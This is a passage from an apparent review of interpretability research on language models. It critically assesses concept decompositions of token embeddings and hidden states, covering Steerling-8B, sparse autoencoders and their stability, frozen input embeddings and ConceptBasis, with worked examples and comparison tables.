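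They also report that the concepts account for 87.6% of the prediction after the second stage of training, and 89.3% after instruction tuning. To get these figures, they take the absolute contributions of the known part, the unknown part and the residual to a token's logit, and divide the sum of the first two by the sum of all three. Both figures combine labelled and unlabelled concepts, so we can't tell from them how much the labelled ones contribute.

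Using absolute values can also exaggerate the concepts' role. Suppose the known part adds 10 to a logit, the unknown part subtracts 9 and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is 19/20, or 95%, but their net contribution is 1, which is half of the final logit of 2. A term that adds the same amount to every token's logit also increases the share without affecting any prediction.

Removing the residual is a better test. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement, reports that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the named and unknown concepts together carry most of the information those tasks need. Removing the unknown concepts as well would show how well the model performs with only the named ones.

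Training without a residual hurts performance much more. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the concepts' share to 100% by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from about 36% to 31%.

### Steering with the concept vectors

If the model computes with a concept's vector, adding more of that vector should make the concept appear in the text it generates. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts, adding each concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers before the concept module. Another language model scored the generated text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality.

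| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it considerably reduced quality. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The exact sum covers only the last step, from the hidden state to the logits. A vector added earlier must pass through non-linear layers that were not trained to handle it during pretraining.

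The further training included short phases that taught the model to activate an added concept and favor words associated with it. In a smaller comparison, these phases raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24. The final model's harmonic mean is close to that of prompting, but Madsen and colleagues tested prompting only on the earlier model. Because the training rewarded the associated words, successful steering afterwards is weaker evidence that the vectors already had the right meaning.

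### Exact terms and correct labels

The three parts add up to h for any set of concept vectors, even random ones, because the residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are right. In normal use, the module passes on the same hidden state that it received. Steerling differs from an ordinary model decomposed in the same way because its training pushes information into the concept terms.

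Madsen and colleagues make a related distinction between causal faithfulness, where an attribution correctly predicts the effect of changing a term, and semantic faithfulness, where the label describes what the term encodes. In their example, a concept labelled *sports* also encodes gender. Its contribution to every logit could be calculated exactly, but a reader who relied on the label would miss the gender information.

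One experiment shows that labels can get worse while the sum stays exact. It compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models that differed in how often labelled coefficients replaced predicted ones during training. A language model rated how well each concept's top tokens matched its label on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means that most tokens fit the label and 3 that a significant number do not. The average was about 3.7 when the replacement rate stayed at one half, and about 2.6 when it fell to zero. The two models had similar benchmark scores. Steerling itself scored 3.77 on the label rating before instruction tuning.

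Guide Labs reports an AUC of 0.962 for recognizing known concepts in text. This is evidence that the coefficients track their concepts, but a coefficient can be high in exactly the right passages while its vector favors unrelated tokens.

A concept's vector also lowers some logits, which a list of top tokens doesn't show. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, the model became more likely to produce *problem* and *breakpoints*, because the vector had been lowering their logits. They now subtract only the positive contributions when they suppress a concept. This avoids the side effect, but the negative contributions remain part of the concept term in every unedited prediction.

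The unknown concepts start without labels, so someone has to interpret them, as they would the atoms of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* found the unknown concepts somewhat less coherent than the known ones. Their coherence scores were typically 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.35–0.45 for the known concepts, though the two distributions overlapped considerably.

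A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This is too strong as stated, since changing a concept term in the module changes the logits by a known amount. But the effect may come from information that the label doesn't describe. One could check this by collecting passages that are equally about sport and testing whether the *sports* coefficient still predicts something else about them, such as the athletes' gender.

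## How much of a running model does a token-embedding decomposition explain?

A model uses its token vectors only at the input and the output. At the output, a decomposition exactly explains how the final hidden state is turned into a token's logit. The logit is the dot product of that state with the token's unembedding vector, so it splits into one term per concept plus a term for the reconstruction error. Suppose the unembedding vector of *wolf* is 1.5 *animal* + 2.5 *predator*, and the final hidden state has dot products of 2 with *animal* and 1 with *predator*. The logit is then 1.5 × 2 + 2.5 × 1 = 5.5. The coefficients 1.5 and 2.5 are the same in every text, but they don't explain why the layers produced that hidden state.

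At the input, a decomposition describes what the first layer receives. Whatever the model works out from the rest of the text comes later.

### What a fixed vector leaves out

The word *real* can mean "genuine" or the currency of Brazil. Its token embedding can contain both senses, as the atoms of discourse suggest for *tie*, but it can't indicate which one a sentence uses. Feucht and colleagues tested analogies between countries and currencies on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b. Accuracy was much lower when the model read each word alone than when it read the word after "You will have to pay in". They suggest that currencies like the *real* are hard to recognise out of context.

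The embedding matrix also has no row for a word that the tokenizer splits. If *unhappiness* becomes *un*, *h* and *appiness*, the model receives three vectors, at least two of which have little to do with happiness. Representing the word as a frame keeps the pieces in order, but each piece still has only its own vector.

### How the layers assemble a word

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of words that its tokenizer splits. The study took 10,000 such words and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces. It then used a simple classifier to distinguish words from nonwords based on the hidden state at the last piece. Accuracy was little better than chance in the first few layers but reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last piece, accuracy reached only 61%, so the difference depends on the word being complete.

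They also split words that normally have their own token, such as *cats* into *ca* and *ts*, and compared the hidden state at the last piece with every row of the input embedding matrix. At layer 15, the closest row was the original word's more than 80% of the time. The static vectors are therefore useful for identifying words halfway through the model, even when the model never received the word's own row.

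For words without their own row in the embedding matrix, Patchscopes was used to test whether the model could repeat the word from the hidden state of its last token. The model repeated 64% of these words from the best layers (5 to 7) and 77% from at least one layer. Repeating a word shows that the hidden state identifies the word, but not that the state contains its meaning.

The model seems to assemble a split word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the word's last piece draws heavily on the earlier pieces through attention, which moves information between positions. The feedforward networks, which process each position separately, then add vectors that resemble the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed these additions, the share of split words they could recognise in the hidden states fell from 85% to 18%. Their method guarantees some of that drop, because they chose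 what to remove by its resemblance to the word they were looking for.

A test on capital cities is more convincing. When country names were split in two, the model completed "The capital of … is" correctly 88% of the time. Removing random feedforward additions lowered this to 74%, and removing the same number of additions that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%.

The vectors of a split word's pieces are a poor substitute for the hidden state the model assembles from them. Kaplan and colleagues gave split words new rows in the input and output matrices, either by averaging the rows of the pieces or by mapping the assembled hidden state back into each matrix. They briefly trained a small correction for both versions. They counted a prediction as correct if it was either the new token or the word's usual first piece. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted these words correctly 18%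 of the time with the averages and 28% with the assembled vectors, compared with 32% for the original model. Decomposing the rows of *un*, *h* and *appiness* would therefore miss much of the information the model has about *unhappiness*.

### Models with meaningless input vectors

Since the layers build so much of a token's meaning, the input matrix may not need to contain any. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, tested this by drawing each token's text as a small image and compressing the images into vectors with PCA. These vectors, which reflect what a token looks like, stayed frozen throughout training. In models with up to 0.5 billion parameters, trained on about 9 billion tokens, training loss fell almost exactly as it did with trainable embeddings. Frozen images of random noise also worked, although training was 5 to 10 times slower.

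Bochkov concludes that meaning arises in the layers and is not a property of the embedding matrix. One argument is that a model with frozen embeddings scored 22.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while its counterpart with trainable embeddings scored 11.4%. But guessing among four answers gives 25%, so neither score shows any ability to answer the questions, and the gap isn't evidence that freezing helps.

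Two later studies used input vectors that don't encode even the token's appearance. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026) represents each token by its number in binary, so token 6 in a vocabulary of eight would be 110. A vocabulary of 65,536 needs 16 digits, which are repeated 64 times to fill the vector's 1,024 coordinates. Over three training runs each, models of about 0.5 billion parameters had an average perplexity of 2.36 with these codes and 2.44 with learned embeddings. Runs of the same design differed by more than the gap between these averages, so the result shows only that the two methods performed about equally well.

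A larger test showed a clear disadvantage to using fixed codes. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) trained five models of 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Four used fixed codes, with variations such as mixing the digits, rescaling the codes or adding a layer.

| Test | Learned embeddings | Fixed codes, four models |
|---|---|---|
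| Choosing sensible continuations (HellaSwag) | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 66.0% | 60.7–64.4% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% |

All five models score far above chance on HellaSwag (25%) and PIQA (50%). The model with an extra layer still fell short, although the layer replaced about two-thirds of the parameters lost with the embedding matrix. More training did not close the gap either. On LAMBADA, the model with plain codes was 3.3 points behind after 48 billion tokens and 5.0 points behind at the end. Each design had only one run, so small differences between the four fixed versions mean little.

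These codes decompose perfectly into 16 atoms, one for each binary digit, and none of the atoms is a concept. Decomposing this input matrix would reveal nothing about language, yet the model can predict text. So a model may represent a concept in its layers even when that concept is missing from a decomposition of its token embeddings.

Training still puts meaning into ordinary embeddings, which it can change, and later layers use that meaning. For instance, changing the plural atom in Gemma's embeddings changed which verbs the model preferred. The fixed-code models also had trainable output matrices, so their unembedding vectors could still reflect concepts.

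Freezing the embeddings is much more harmful in some other designs. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) reports results for a model that generates text by gradually removing noise from embedding vectors. With 768 dimensions, its perplexity was 28.4 with learned embeddings, 69.8 with frozen random ones and 52.7 with frozen embeddings from BERT. The BERT embeddings did better than random ones, presumably because of their learned structure, but were still a poor fit for this model. The model also has to recover the embeddings from noise, so the distances between them matter more than in an ordinary transformer.

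### Separating meaning from spelling

Hidden states contain a word's spelling as well as its meaning, which can obscure the relations between concepts. Feucht and colleagues used the model's attention heads to separate the two. A head reads from a hidden state with one matrix and writes its result with another, and the product of the two matrices determines what the head copies. The researchers summed these products over the 80 heads that best copy word meanings, and separately over the 80 that best copy exact tokens. Multiplying a hidden state by either sum emphasizes the kind of information that the heads in that sum copy.

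To test *Athens* − *Greece* + *China*, Feucht and colleagues took each word's hidden state after the phrase "She travelled to", transformed it using the concept heads, and checked whether *Beijing* was the closest word in the task to the result of the arithmetic. Accuracy on such analogies was 80%, about the same as when the model answered from a prompt with five examples. For changes of form such as *code* to *coding*, they report about 80% accuracy with the token heads and 30% with the untransformed states. The arithmetic worked for plural nouns with both sets of heads, but for verb forms such as *searches* it worked only with the token heads.

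Neither transformation restricts the hidden states to a smaller space, but keeping only 256 of their 4,096 directions hardly changed the results, so the arithmetic works with only a small part of the hidden state. The test is also easier because it searches only the words of one task instead of the whole vocabulary.

Token embeddings also mix meaning and spelling, since ICA found axes in them for initial letters as well as for royalty and film. But the heads in this experiment take hidden states as input. Applying the same transformations to rows of the embedding matrix would show how much of the separation is possible before the first layer.

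### Keeping track of pairs

A plain sum can't represent which concepts belong together. *Denmark* + *krone* + *Mexico* + *peso* gives the same vector whichever country uses the peso. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) therefore translates hidden states into a vector symbolic architecture, which multiplies vectors as well as adding them. Each concept gets a random code of 4,096 coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and random codes of this length are nearly orthogonal.

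*Binding* joins two concepts by multiplying their codes coordinate by coordinate. If *Mexico* is (1, −1, 1, −1) and *peso* is (1, 1, −1, −1), binding gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which is orthogonal to both. Multiplying the result by *Mexico* gives back *peso*, because each coordinate of *Mexico* squares to 1.

*Bundling* combines concepts into a set by adding their codes. The codes for *Mexico* and *peso* add up to (2, 0, 0, −2), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each code. Bundling then usually keeps only the sign of each coordinate.

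With ⊙ for binding, the analogy between the two currencies becomes

(*Denmark* ⊙ *krone*) + (*Mexico* ⊙ *peso*).

Multiplying by *Mexico* gives *peso* plus a term that resembles none of the codes, so one can look up Mexico's currency in the sum.

Bronzini and colleagues trained a small neural network to produce such sums from a model's hidden states. When the model read "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", for example, the network had to produce the sum for the whole analogy, including the missing word, *peso*. They used 2,996 concepts and six language models with 355 million to 109 billion parameters.

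In a test with new wording ("Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to"), the probe's top concept was the missing word 83% of the time on average. The best language model predicted that word as the next token 48% of the time. In two of the models, though, the probe found no concept in 90% of arithmetic analogies and 35% of hierarchy analogies, compared with about 5% of factual ones.

Bronzini and colleagues take the high success rate as evidence that the model often represents an answer it fails to give. I don't think the test shows this, because it reused the word pairs from training. The probe could have learned to output *peso* for a question about currency and *Mexico*, even if the model didn't represent that answer. Their control with scrambled hidden states doesn't rule this out, since scrambling also destroys the information about *Mexico*. Leaving some pairs out of training would be a better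 check. The main probe also works in only one direction, from hidden states to codes, so it can't test whether changing a concept changes the output.

They also trained a bundling-only version on questions about Wikipedia articles. The cosine between predicted and correct codes was 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.24 for scrambled hidden states. The same model had reached 0.89 on the analogies, where every input has the same structure, so the analogy results are weak evidence of how well the method works on ordinary text.

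### Averaging tokens into a sentence

Averaging token vectors preserves their decomposition into weighted sums of concept vectors. Many sentence-embedding models average the contextual vectors of a sentence's tokens. If each token vector equals a shared dictionary D times that token's code zₜ, the average vector equals D times the average code. For example, a sentence of two tokens with codes (2, 0) and (0, 4) has the code (1, 2). Reconstruction errors average in the same way.

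Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, decomposed sentence vectors from three models using dictionaries trained on about 140,000 tokens of American English. They trained the codes to rebuild each token's contextual vector and to predict its part of speech and grammatical role. They also trained the codes to rebuild the token's static vector, which was meant to separate the word itself from what the context adds.

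For the smallest model, a dictionary of 64 atoms worked well. One atom was active for adjectives such as *technical* and *major*, and 92% of its tokens modified a noun. Another was active mostly for numbers. Training rewarded the codes for predicting grammar, so atoms like these are expected and don't show that the model itself uses such units.

Tehenan and colleagues measure an atom's contribution to a sentence by multiplying its average coefficient by its dot product with the sentence vector. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, and punctuation contributed little. But these are totals for each word class, so common classes have an advantage. Contributions per token would show whether a noun matters more than, say, an adjective.

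Averaging static embeddings gives *the dog bit the man* and *the man bit the dog* the same vector, because the two sentences have the same tokens. Their contextual vectors can differ, but the model's layers produce those differences, which a dictionary for the embedding matrix doesn't describe.

### What carries over to hidden states

A weighted sum of concept vectors remains a weighted sum after every linear step. For a given set of attention weights, an attention head multiplies its input vectors by a matrix and adds up the results. The matrix changes the concept vectors but not their coefficients. (The normalisation before the head rescales all the concept vectors in an input equally.) The feedforward networks are not linear, so doubling a concept's coefficient need not double its effect, and two concepts together can have an effect that neither has alone.

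A claim about a particular direction at a given layer needs evidence from that layer. For example, the overlaps between scales such as *kind*–*cruel* also appear in hidden states, but the tree pattern from WordNet is much weaker in the middle layers.

Marinov and colleagues whiten with the covariance of the unembedding vectors. They justify this with the softmax formula, which involves only the final hidden state, so the justification gives no reason to expect independent concepts to be orthogonal in earlier layers.

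A clear pattern in a hidden layer may have little effect on the output. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studied how a model separates numbers by digit count. The categories were most distinct in layers 16 to 27, but shifting the hidden states along the category direction in those layers changed the model's confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06. The same kind of shift in layers 5 and 8, where the pattern was still forming, changed it by up to 0.62 and had 44 to 70 times the effect of shifts in random directions.

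## Which of the claimed interpretability properties have been tested, and which hold?

Papers on the subject use "interpretable" for at least seven properties. A decomposition may have some of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Readable names | A concept's label tells a person which tokens score high on it | Word intrusion, or predicting held-out labels |
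| Separability | Changing one concept leaves the readings of the others alone | Overlap between concept vectors, or side effects of an edit |
| Additivity | The vectors for several concepts add up to the vector for their combination | Add them and see what the sum is closest to |
| Completeness | The weighted sum reproduces the whole vector | Reconstruction error on new vectors, or running the model on rebuilt ones |
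| Uniqueness | Only one set of coefficients, or only one dictionary, fits | A proof, plus a check that real vectors meet its conditions |
| Stability | Repeating the procedure gives the same concept vectors | Rerun with another random seed or other data, then match the results |
| Use by the model | The layers respond to the concept vector as its label predicts | Change a vector along it and observe the output |

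### Where the properties conflict

In its strictest form, separability requires all the concept vectors to be at right angles (orthogonal), which is impossible for a dictionary of more than d concept vectors in d dimensions. If a weighted sum of nonzero orthogonal vectors equals zero, taking its dot product with any one of them removes every other term, so that vector's weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent vectors.

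The loss can be small. For M vectors of length 1, the root-mean-square (RMS) cosine between pairs is at least

√((M − d) / (d(M − 1))),

a result known as the Welch bound. Three vectors in a plane can do no better than 0.5, which they reach when they are 120 degrees apart. For the 16,384 atoms that Solinsky and Pakhomov fitted to Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional embeddings, the minimum is only 0.019.

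Readable names conflict with completeness when a short code leaves too much out, as when Templeton's 20-term word equations lost most of the analogies. Names can also conflict with separability, because people's concepts are often correlated. If a *kind*–*cruel* axis shares nothing with a *soft*–*hard* axis, it measures something narrower than what people call kindness.

### When a sparse code is the only one

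A basis gives every vector exactly one set of coefficients, but an overcomplete dictionary can guarantee a unique code only among sparse codes. Suppose a vector had two different codes with at most K atoms each. Their difference would be a combination of at most 2K atoms, with coefficients that are not all zero, that adds up to zero. If every set of 2K atoms is linearly independent, this is impossible, so a vector has at most one code with K atoms or fewer.

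The three atoms in the *wolf* example are *animal* (1, 0), *predator* (0.6, 0.8) and *dangerous* (0, 1). Any two are linearly independent, so one-atom codes are unique. For example, no multiple of *animal* or *dangerous* equals twice *predator*, which is (1.2, 1.6). But if codes can use two atoms, 1.2 *animal* + 1.6 *dangerous* gives the same vector. With more than three atoms, guaranteeing unique two-atom codes requires any four of them to be linearly independent, which takes at least four dimensions.

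Nobody can check every set of 2K atoms in a large dictionary, so theorists use a cruder condition. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two atoms. Codes with K atoms are unique if

μ < 1/(2K − 1).

The L1 penalty also finds the right code if no pair of atoms has a cosine above a limit, which is 0.053 for K = 10 and 0.016 for K = 32. Even random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.022, so they fail this condition at K = 32. Failing does not prove that an equally sparse alternative exists, because the condition covers the worst case.

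All this assumes a given dictionary and a code that reconstructs each vector exactly. But another dictionary might fit the same vectors equally well, and in practice codes reconstruct the vectors with some error.

### The "Atoms Theory"

In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) claim such a guarantee for real models. They assume that every hidden state is an exact sum of a few nearly orthogonal atoms, and prove that an SAE with a threshold can then recover them. They trained one SAE for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the hidden activations at the last token of 20,391 names, such as *Beijing* and *Mac OS*. The SAEs explained 99.9% of the variance. By their account, more than 99.8% of the atoms meet the uniqueness condition, compared with 68.2% of the features from standard SAEs and 0.5% of neurons.

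The 99.8% figure does not show that the codes are unique. The theorem limits the overlap between every pair of atoms, but Hu and colleagues use a quantile instead of the maximum, which ignores the pairs that overlap most. In layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, a code has up to about 15 active atoms, which puts the limit at 0.034. About 0.2% of pairs exceed it, and because the layer has more than 36,000 atoms, the average atom exceeds the limit with about 80 others.

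The SAE also has more atoms than training vectors, so it could have memorised each name as its own atom. In a scaling experiment with up to 73,728 names, the SAE size needed for a good fit grew more slowly than the number of names, which is some evidence against pure memorisation. Reconstructing names left out of training would be a more direct test.

The near-orthogonality is also weak evidence, because Hu and colleagues measure it with an inner product computed from the atoms themselves. This amounts to whitening the atoms, which makes even unrelated vectors closer to orthogonal.

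They don't claim that each atom is a concept a person could name, and their examples are mixed. One layer 6 atom is active for *Beijing*, *Shanghai*, *Wuhan* and other Chinese names, but a layer 1 atom is active for *Mac OS*, the runner *John Treacy* and the video game *Test Drive Le Mans*.

### Concept Component Analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive a decomposition from the training task. They treat concepts such as tense or sentiment as hidden variables that generate both a context and its next token. Under three conditions, they argue, the final hidden state after a context x is approximately

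f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b.

Here ℓ(x) lists the log probability of each concept value given x, the columns of A are the concept vectors, and b is a constant. A value that is certain has a coefficient of log 1 = 0, and one with a probability of 1% has a coefficient of log 0.01 ≈ −4.6. Absent concepts therefore have large negative coefficients, so the method applies its sparsity penalty to an approximation of the probabilities instead of the coefficients.

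Real models meet the three conditions to very different degrees:

- **The unembedding vectors must differ from one another in every dimension.** Liu and colleagues found this to be nearly true in three Pythia models.
- **The context must almost determine every concept.** They trained classifiers on 27 concepts, such as singular or plural, and in the two larger models the classifiers were mostly left with less than 0.15 bits of uncertainty, where 1 bit is a coin flip. But the test used single words, many of which display the concept in their spelling, and took one concept at a time. Ordinary contexts leave much open, such as whether a ruler is a *king* or a *queen*.
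- **The probabilities of the concepts must be nearly the same whichever token comes next.** *King* and *queen* clearly violate this if sex is one of the concepts. Liu and colleagues argue that each token involves only a few concepts, but one such concept is enough to break the condition.

The proof also has a gap. It uses a lemma based on the third condition to discard an unwanted term. But the lemma as printed shows that a different term vanishes, the one with the concepts' log-probabilities, which the theorem keeps. The proof therefore doesn't establish the formula, though the formula may still be a useful approximation.

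In practice, the method compares well with SAEs. Liu and colleagues matched each of the 27 concepts to one of 32,768 learned features and correlated that feature with the output of a classifier trained on the concept. In Pythia 2.8B, the average correlation was 0.81 for the best version of their method, 0.76 for the best SAE and 0.71 for a TopK SAE. TopK features are zero for most words, which makes a high correlation harder to reach and may explain part of the TopK SAE's lower score. On 113 classification tasks with few examples, the method's results did not differ statistically significantly from those of SAEs.

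Even if the formula holds, it does not determine the concepts uniquely, because many choices of A and ℓ(x) give the same hidden states. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether A meets the conditions for unique recovery.

### Do SAEs find the same atoms twice?

If a model's vectors had one true dictionary and SAEs found it, SAEs trained from different random seeds should learn the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a layer of Pythia 160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired the atoms of the two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine, once using the atoms themselves and once using the probe vectors that detect them. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a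 cosine of at least 0.7.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their atoms. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's atoms had no counterpart in any other run. The overlap reflects real agreement, because two random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine as high as 0.7.

Many of the unshared atoms were easy to describe. One was active for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. The atom matched to it in the other SAE was active for fragments inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. So an atom can be interpretable without recurring across runs, and any single run misses atoms that a person would find meaningful.

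Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima in SAE training, and conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Agreement fell with more atoms and with more active atoms per vector, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies had reported over 90% agreement for small L1 SAEs on GPT-2.

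That ranking is based on agreement between runs, and a ranking based on correctness can differ. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true atoms when all atoms were equally common. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed a theory in which unstable SAEs are compatible with a single true dictionary. They prove, under idealised conditions, that a dictionary too small for all the true atoms recovers the most common ones, and that a larger dictionary keeps these and adds rarer ones. Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. Using one atom for the pair would save space, but describing a tree on its own would take two atoms, *sidewalk-tree* and *no sidewalk*. Separate atoms are more efficient as long as trees and sidewalks also appear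 separately.

The theory predicts that atoms in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,000-atom SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their atoms. For principal components, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%.

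These results are consistent with those of Paulo and Belrose. A 4,000-atom SAE learns mainly common features, and Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active atoms were the ones shared by all their runs. Together, the studies suggest that common atoms are fairly stable and rare ones are not. Retraining an SAE on one embedding matrix with several seeds would take little compute and would show which of its atoms recur. In a similar test of ICA on word embeddings, well over half the axes failed to recur reliably.

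### The untrained-model control

Readable descriptions don't require a trained model. Heap and colleagues found that, for the larger Pythia models, atoms from randomly initialised versions were about as easy to describe as atoms from trained ones. In the smallest models, the trained version's atoms were easier to describe, which agrees with an earlier comparison on one-layer models. One of the random versions kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers.

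Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differ in how widely each atom's activity spreads across the vocabulary. The spread stayed low in random models but grew from layer to layer in trained ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts.

The SAEs may describe something real in both trained and random networks. Language is sparse, since any one word is absent from most texts, and a random network may preserve this sparsity. The random-network control therefore doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models. But to tell learned concepts from properties of the input, a study needs a comparison such as the shuffled tokens in the WordNet experiments, or evidence that the model uses the atom.

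### Training for separate concepts

*ConceptBasis* (November 2026), by Zhou and Gerych, is the most direct attempt to make named concepts separable and additive. It uses the vectors of an image-text model and starts from the observation that concept directions overlap for two reasons.

One reason is that concepts occur together. Suppose *red* adds (1, 0) to an image's vector and *round* adds (0, 1). Of ten images, four are red and round, one is only red, one is only round, and four are neither. A common estimate of the direction for *red* is the average vector of the red images minus the average vector of the others, which here is (1, 0.8) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.6). The same method gives (0.6, 1) for *round*. The two estimates have a cosine of 0.88, although the true directions are at right angles.

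Zhou and Gerych avoid this by estimating all the concepts at once. If the rows of Z are the images' vectors and Y records with ones and zeros which concept applies to which image (both centred), their joint ridge regression is

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n,

where n is the number of images. Each row of B is the change in the vector that goes with one concept while the other concepts stay fixed. With α = 0, the regression recovers (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the example. The small penalty they use, α = 0.01, keeps the estimates steady when labels are rare or correlated, and gives (0.94, 0.03) for *red*.

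The other reason is that the model may store two concepts in overlapping directions even after this correction. To reduce this overlap, they leave the image-text model unchanged and train a small network on top of its image vectors, and another on top of its caption vectors. The training keeps matching images and captions close together while penalising the squared cosines between concept directions. The measure of success is the RMS overlap of the K directions,

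overlap = √( Σ (dⱼ · dₖ)² / (K(K − 1)) ), summed over all j ≠ k.

The data are photographs of objects from 1,298 classes, with another 278 classes held out for testing. Zhou and Gerych used a multimodal language model to generate visual properties, merged synonyms, and kept 256 properties to match the 256 dimensions of the new vectors. They then used the model to label each image for every property.

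Additivity was tested by adding up each candidate image's scores on ten properties of a test image and checking whether the right image ranked in the top five of 278. Guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time. Readable names were tested on 174 concepts, using AUC to measure how well each concept's score picks out the images that have it.

| Training | Direction estimate | RMS overlap | Ten-property retrieval | AUC of named scores |
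|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching captions only | Group averages | 0.171 | 0.572 | 0.907 |
| Matching captions only | Joint regression | 0.111 | 0.575 | not reported |
| Same, directions made orthogonal afterwards | Joint regression | 0 | 0.657 | not reported |
| Penalty on overlap of group averages | Group averages | 0.124 | 0.620 | not reported |
| ConceptBasis | Joint regression | 0.057 | 0.728 | 0.868 |
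| Trained on the retrieval task itself | Joint regression | 0.104 | 0.822 | 0.900 |

Compared with penalising the overlap of group averages, ConceptBasis cuts the overlap from 0.124 to 0.057 and raises retrieval from 0.620 to 0.728. Ordinary matching of images and captions stays at about 0.967 throughout. These are averages over five seeds, and the differences are much larger than the variation between seeds.

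Random directions in 256 dimensions have an RMS overlap of 0.0625, so ConceptBasis has reduced the overlap between its named directions to about the level of random ones. It has not reduced the overlap to zero, although that is possible for 256 directions in 256 dimensions.

The table also shows that separability and additivity are different properties. Making the directions exactly orthogonal after training gives perfect separation but only about half of the gain in retrieval, because the images' own vectors still mix the concepts. Training on the retrieval task gives the best retrieval, but the directions overlap nearly twice as much as in ConceptBasis.

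AUC was lower with separated directions (0.868) than with group averages (0.907). In the example, most round things in the sample are red, and the group-average direction for *red* also responds to roundness. This helps when the color in a photograph is hard to make out. A separated direction doesn't use roundness, so it can measure redness more purely and still score lower, as long as the test images have the same correlations. Testing on images that break the correlation, such as green balls, would show whether that happens here. The regression itself probably lowers AUC only a little, since the model trained on retrieval also uses it and reaches 0.900. Most of the drop seems to come from pushing the concepts apart.

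Zhou and Gerych point out that the regression controls only for concepts on the list, and this limit would also apply to token embeddings. The regression step would be easy to transfer by replacing images with tokens and visual properties with WordNet categories. If *mammal* and *animal* were the only categories, the row for *mammal* would estimate how mammals differ from other animals, much like the refinements of Park and colleagues. The networks on top would be harder to transfer because a language model's layers were trained on the original embeddings.

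### The methods side by side

In the table below, "tested" means an experiment or a proof at least partly supports the property, "contradicted" means the evidence is against it, and "untested" means the studies of the method don't settle whether it holds. The "Unique" column covers whether only one set of coefficients fits, given the concept vectors.

The evidence for several entries does not come from token embeddings. The stability result for learned dictionaries comes from hidden layers, and SpLiCE and ConceptBasis work on images. The WordNet vectors do have near-zero cosines, but many of these also appear when the tokens are shuffled.

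| Method | Readable names | Separable | Additive | Complete | Unique | Stable | Used by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA axes | tested | tested | untested | tested | tested | contradicted | untested |
| Learned dictionaries and SAEs | tested | untested | tested | tested | untested | contradicted | tested |
| Word atoms for text (*Word Equations*) | tested | contradicted | untested | contradicted | untested | untested | untested |
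| Word atoms for images (SpLiCE) | contradicted | contradicted | tested | contradicted | untested | untested | untested |
| Base words plus offsets (*Vocab Diet*) | tested | untested | tested | tested | tested | untested | tested |
| Similarity to Wikipedia categories | tested | untested | untested | contradicted | untested | untested | untested |
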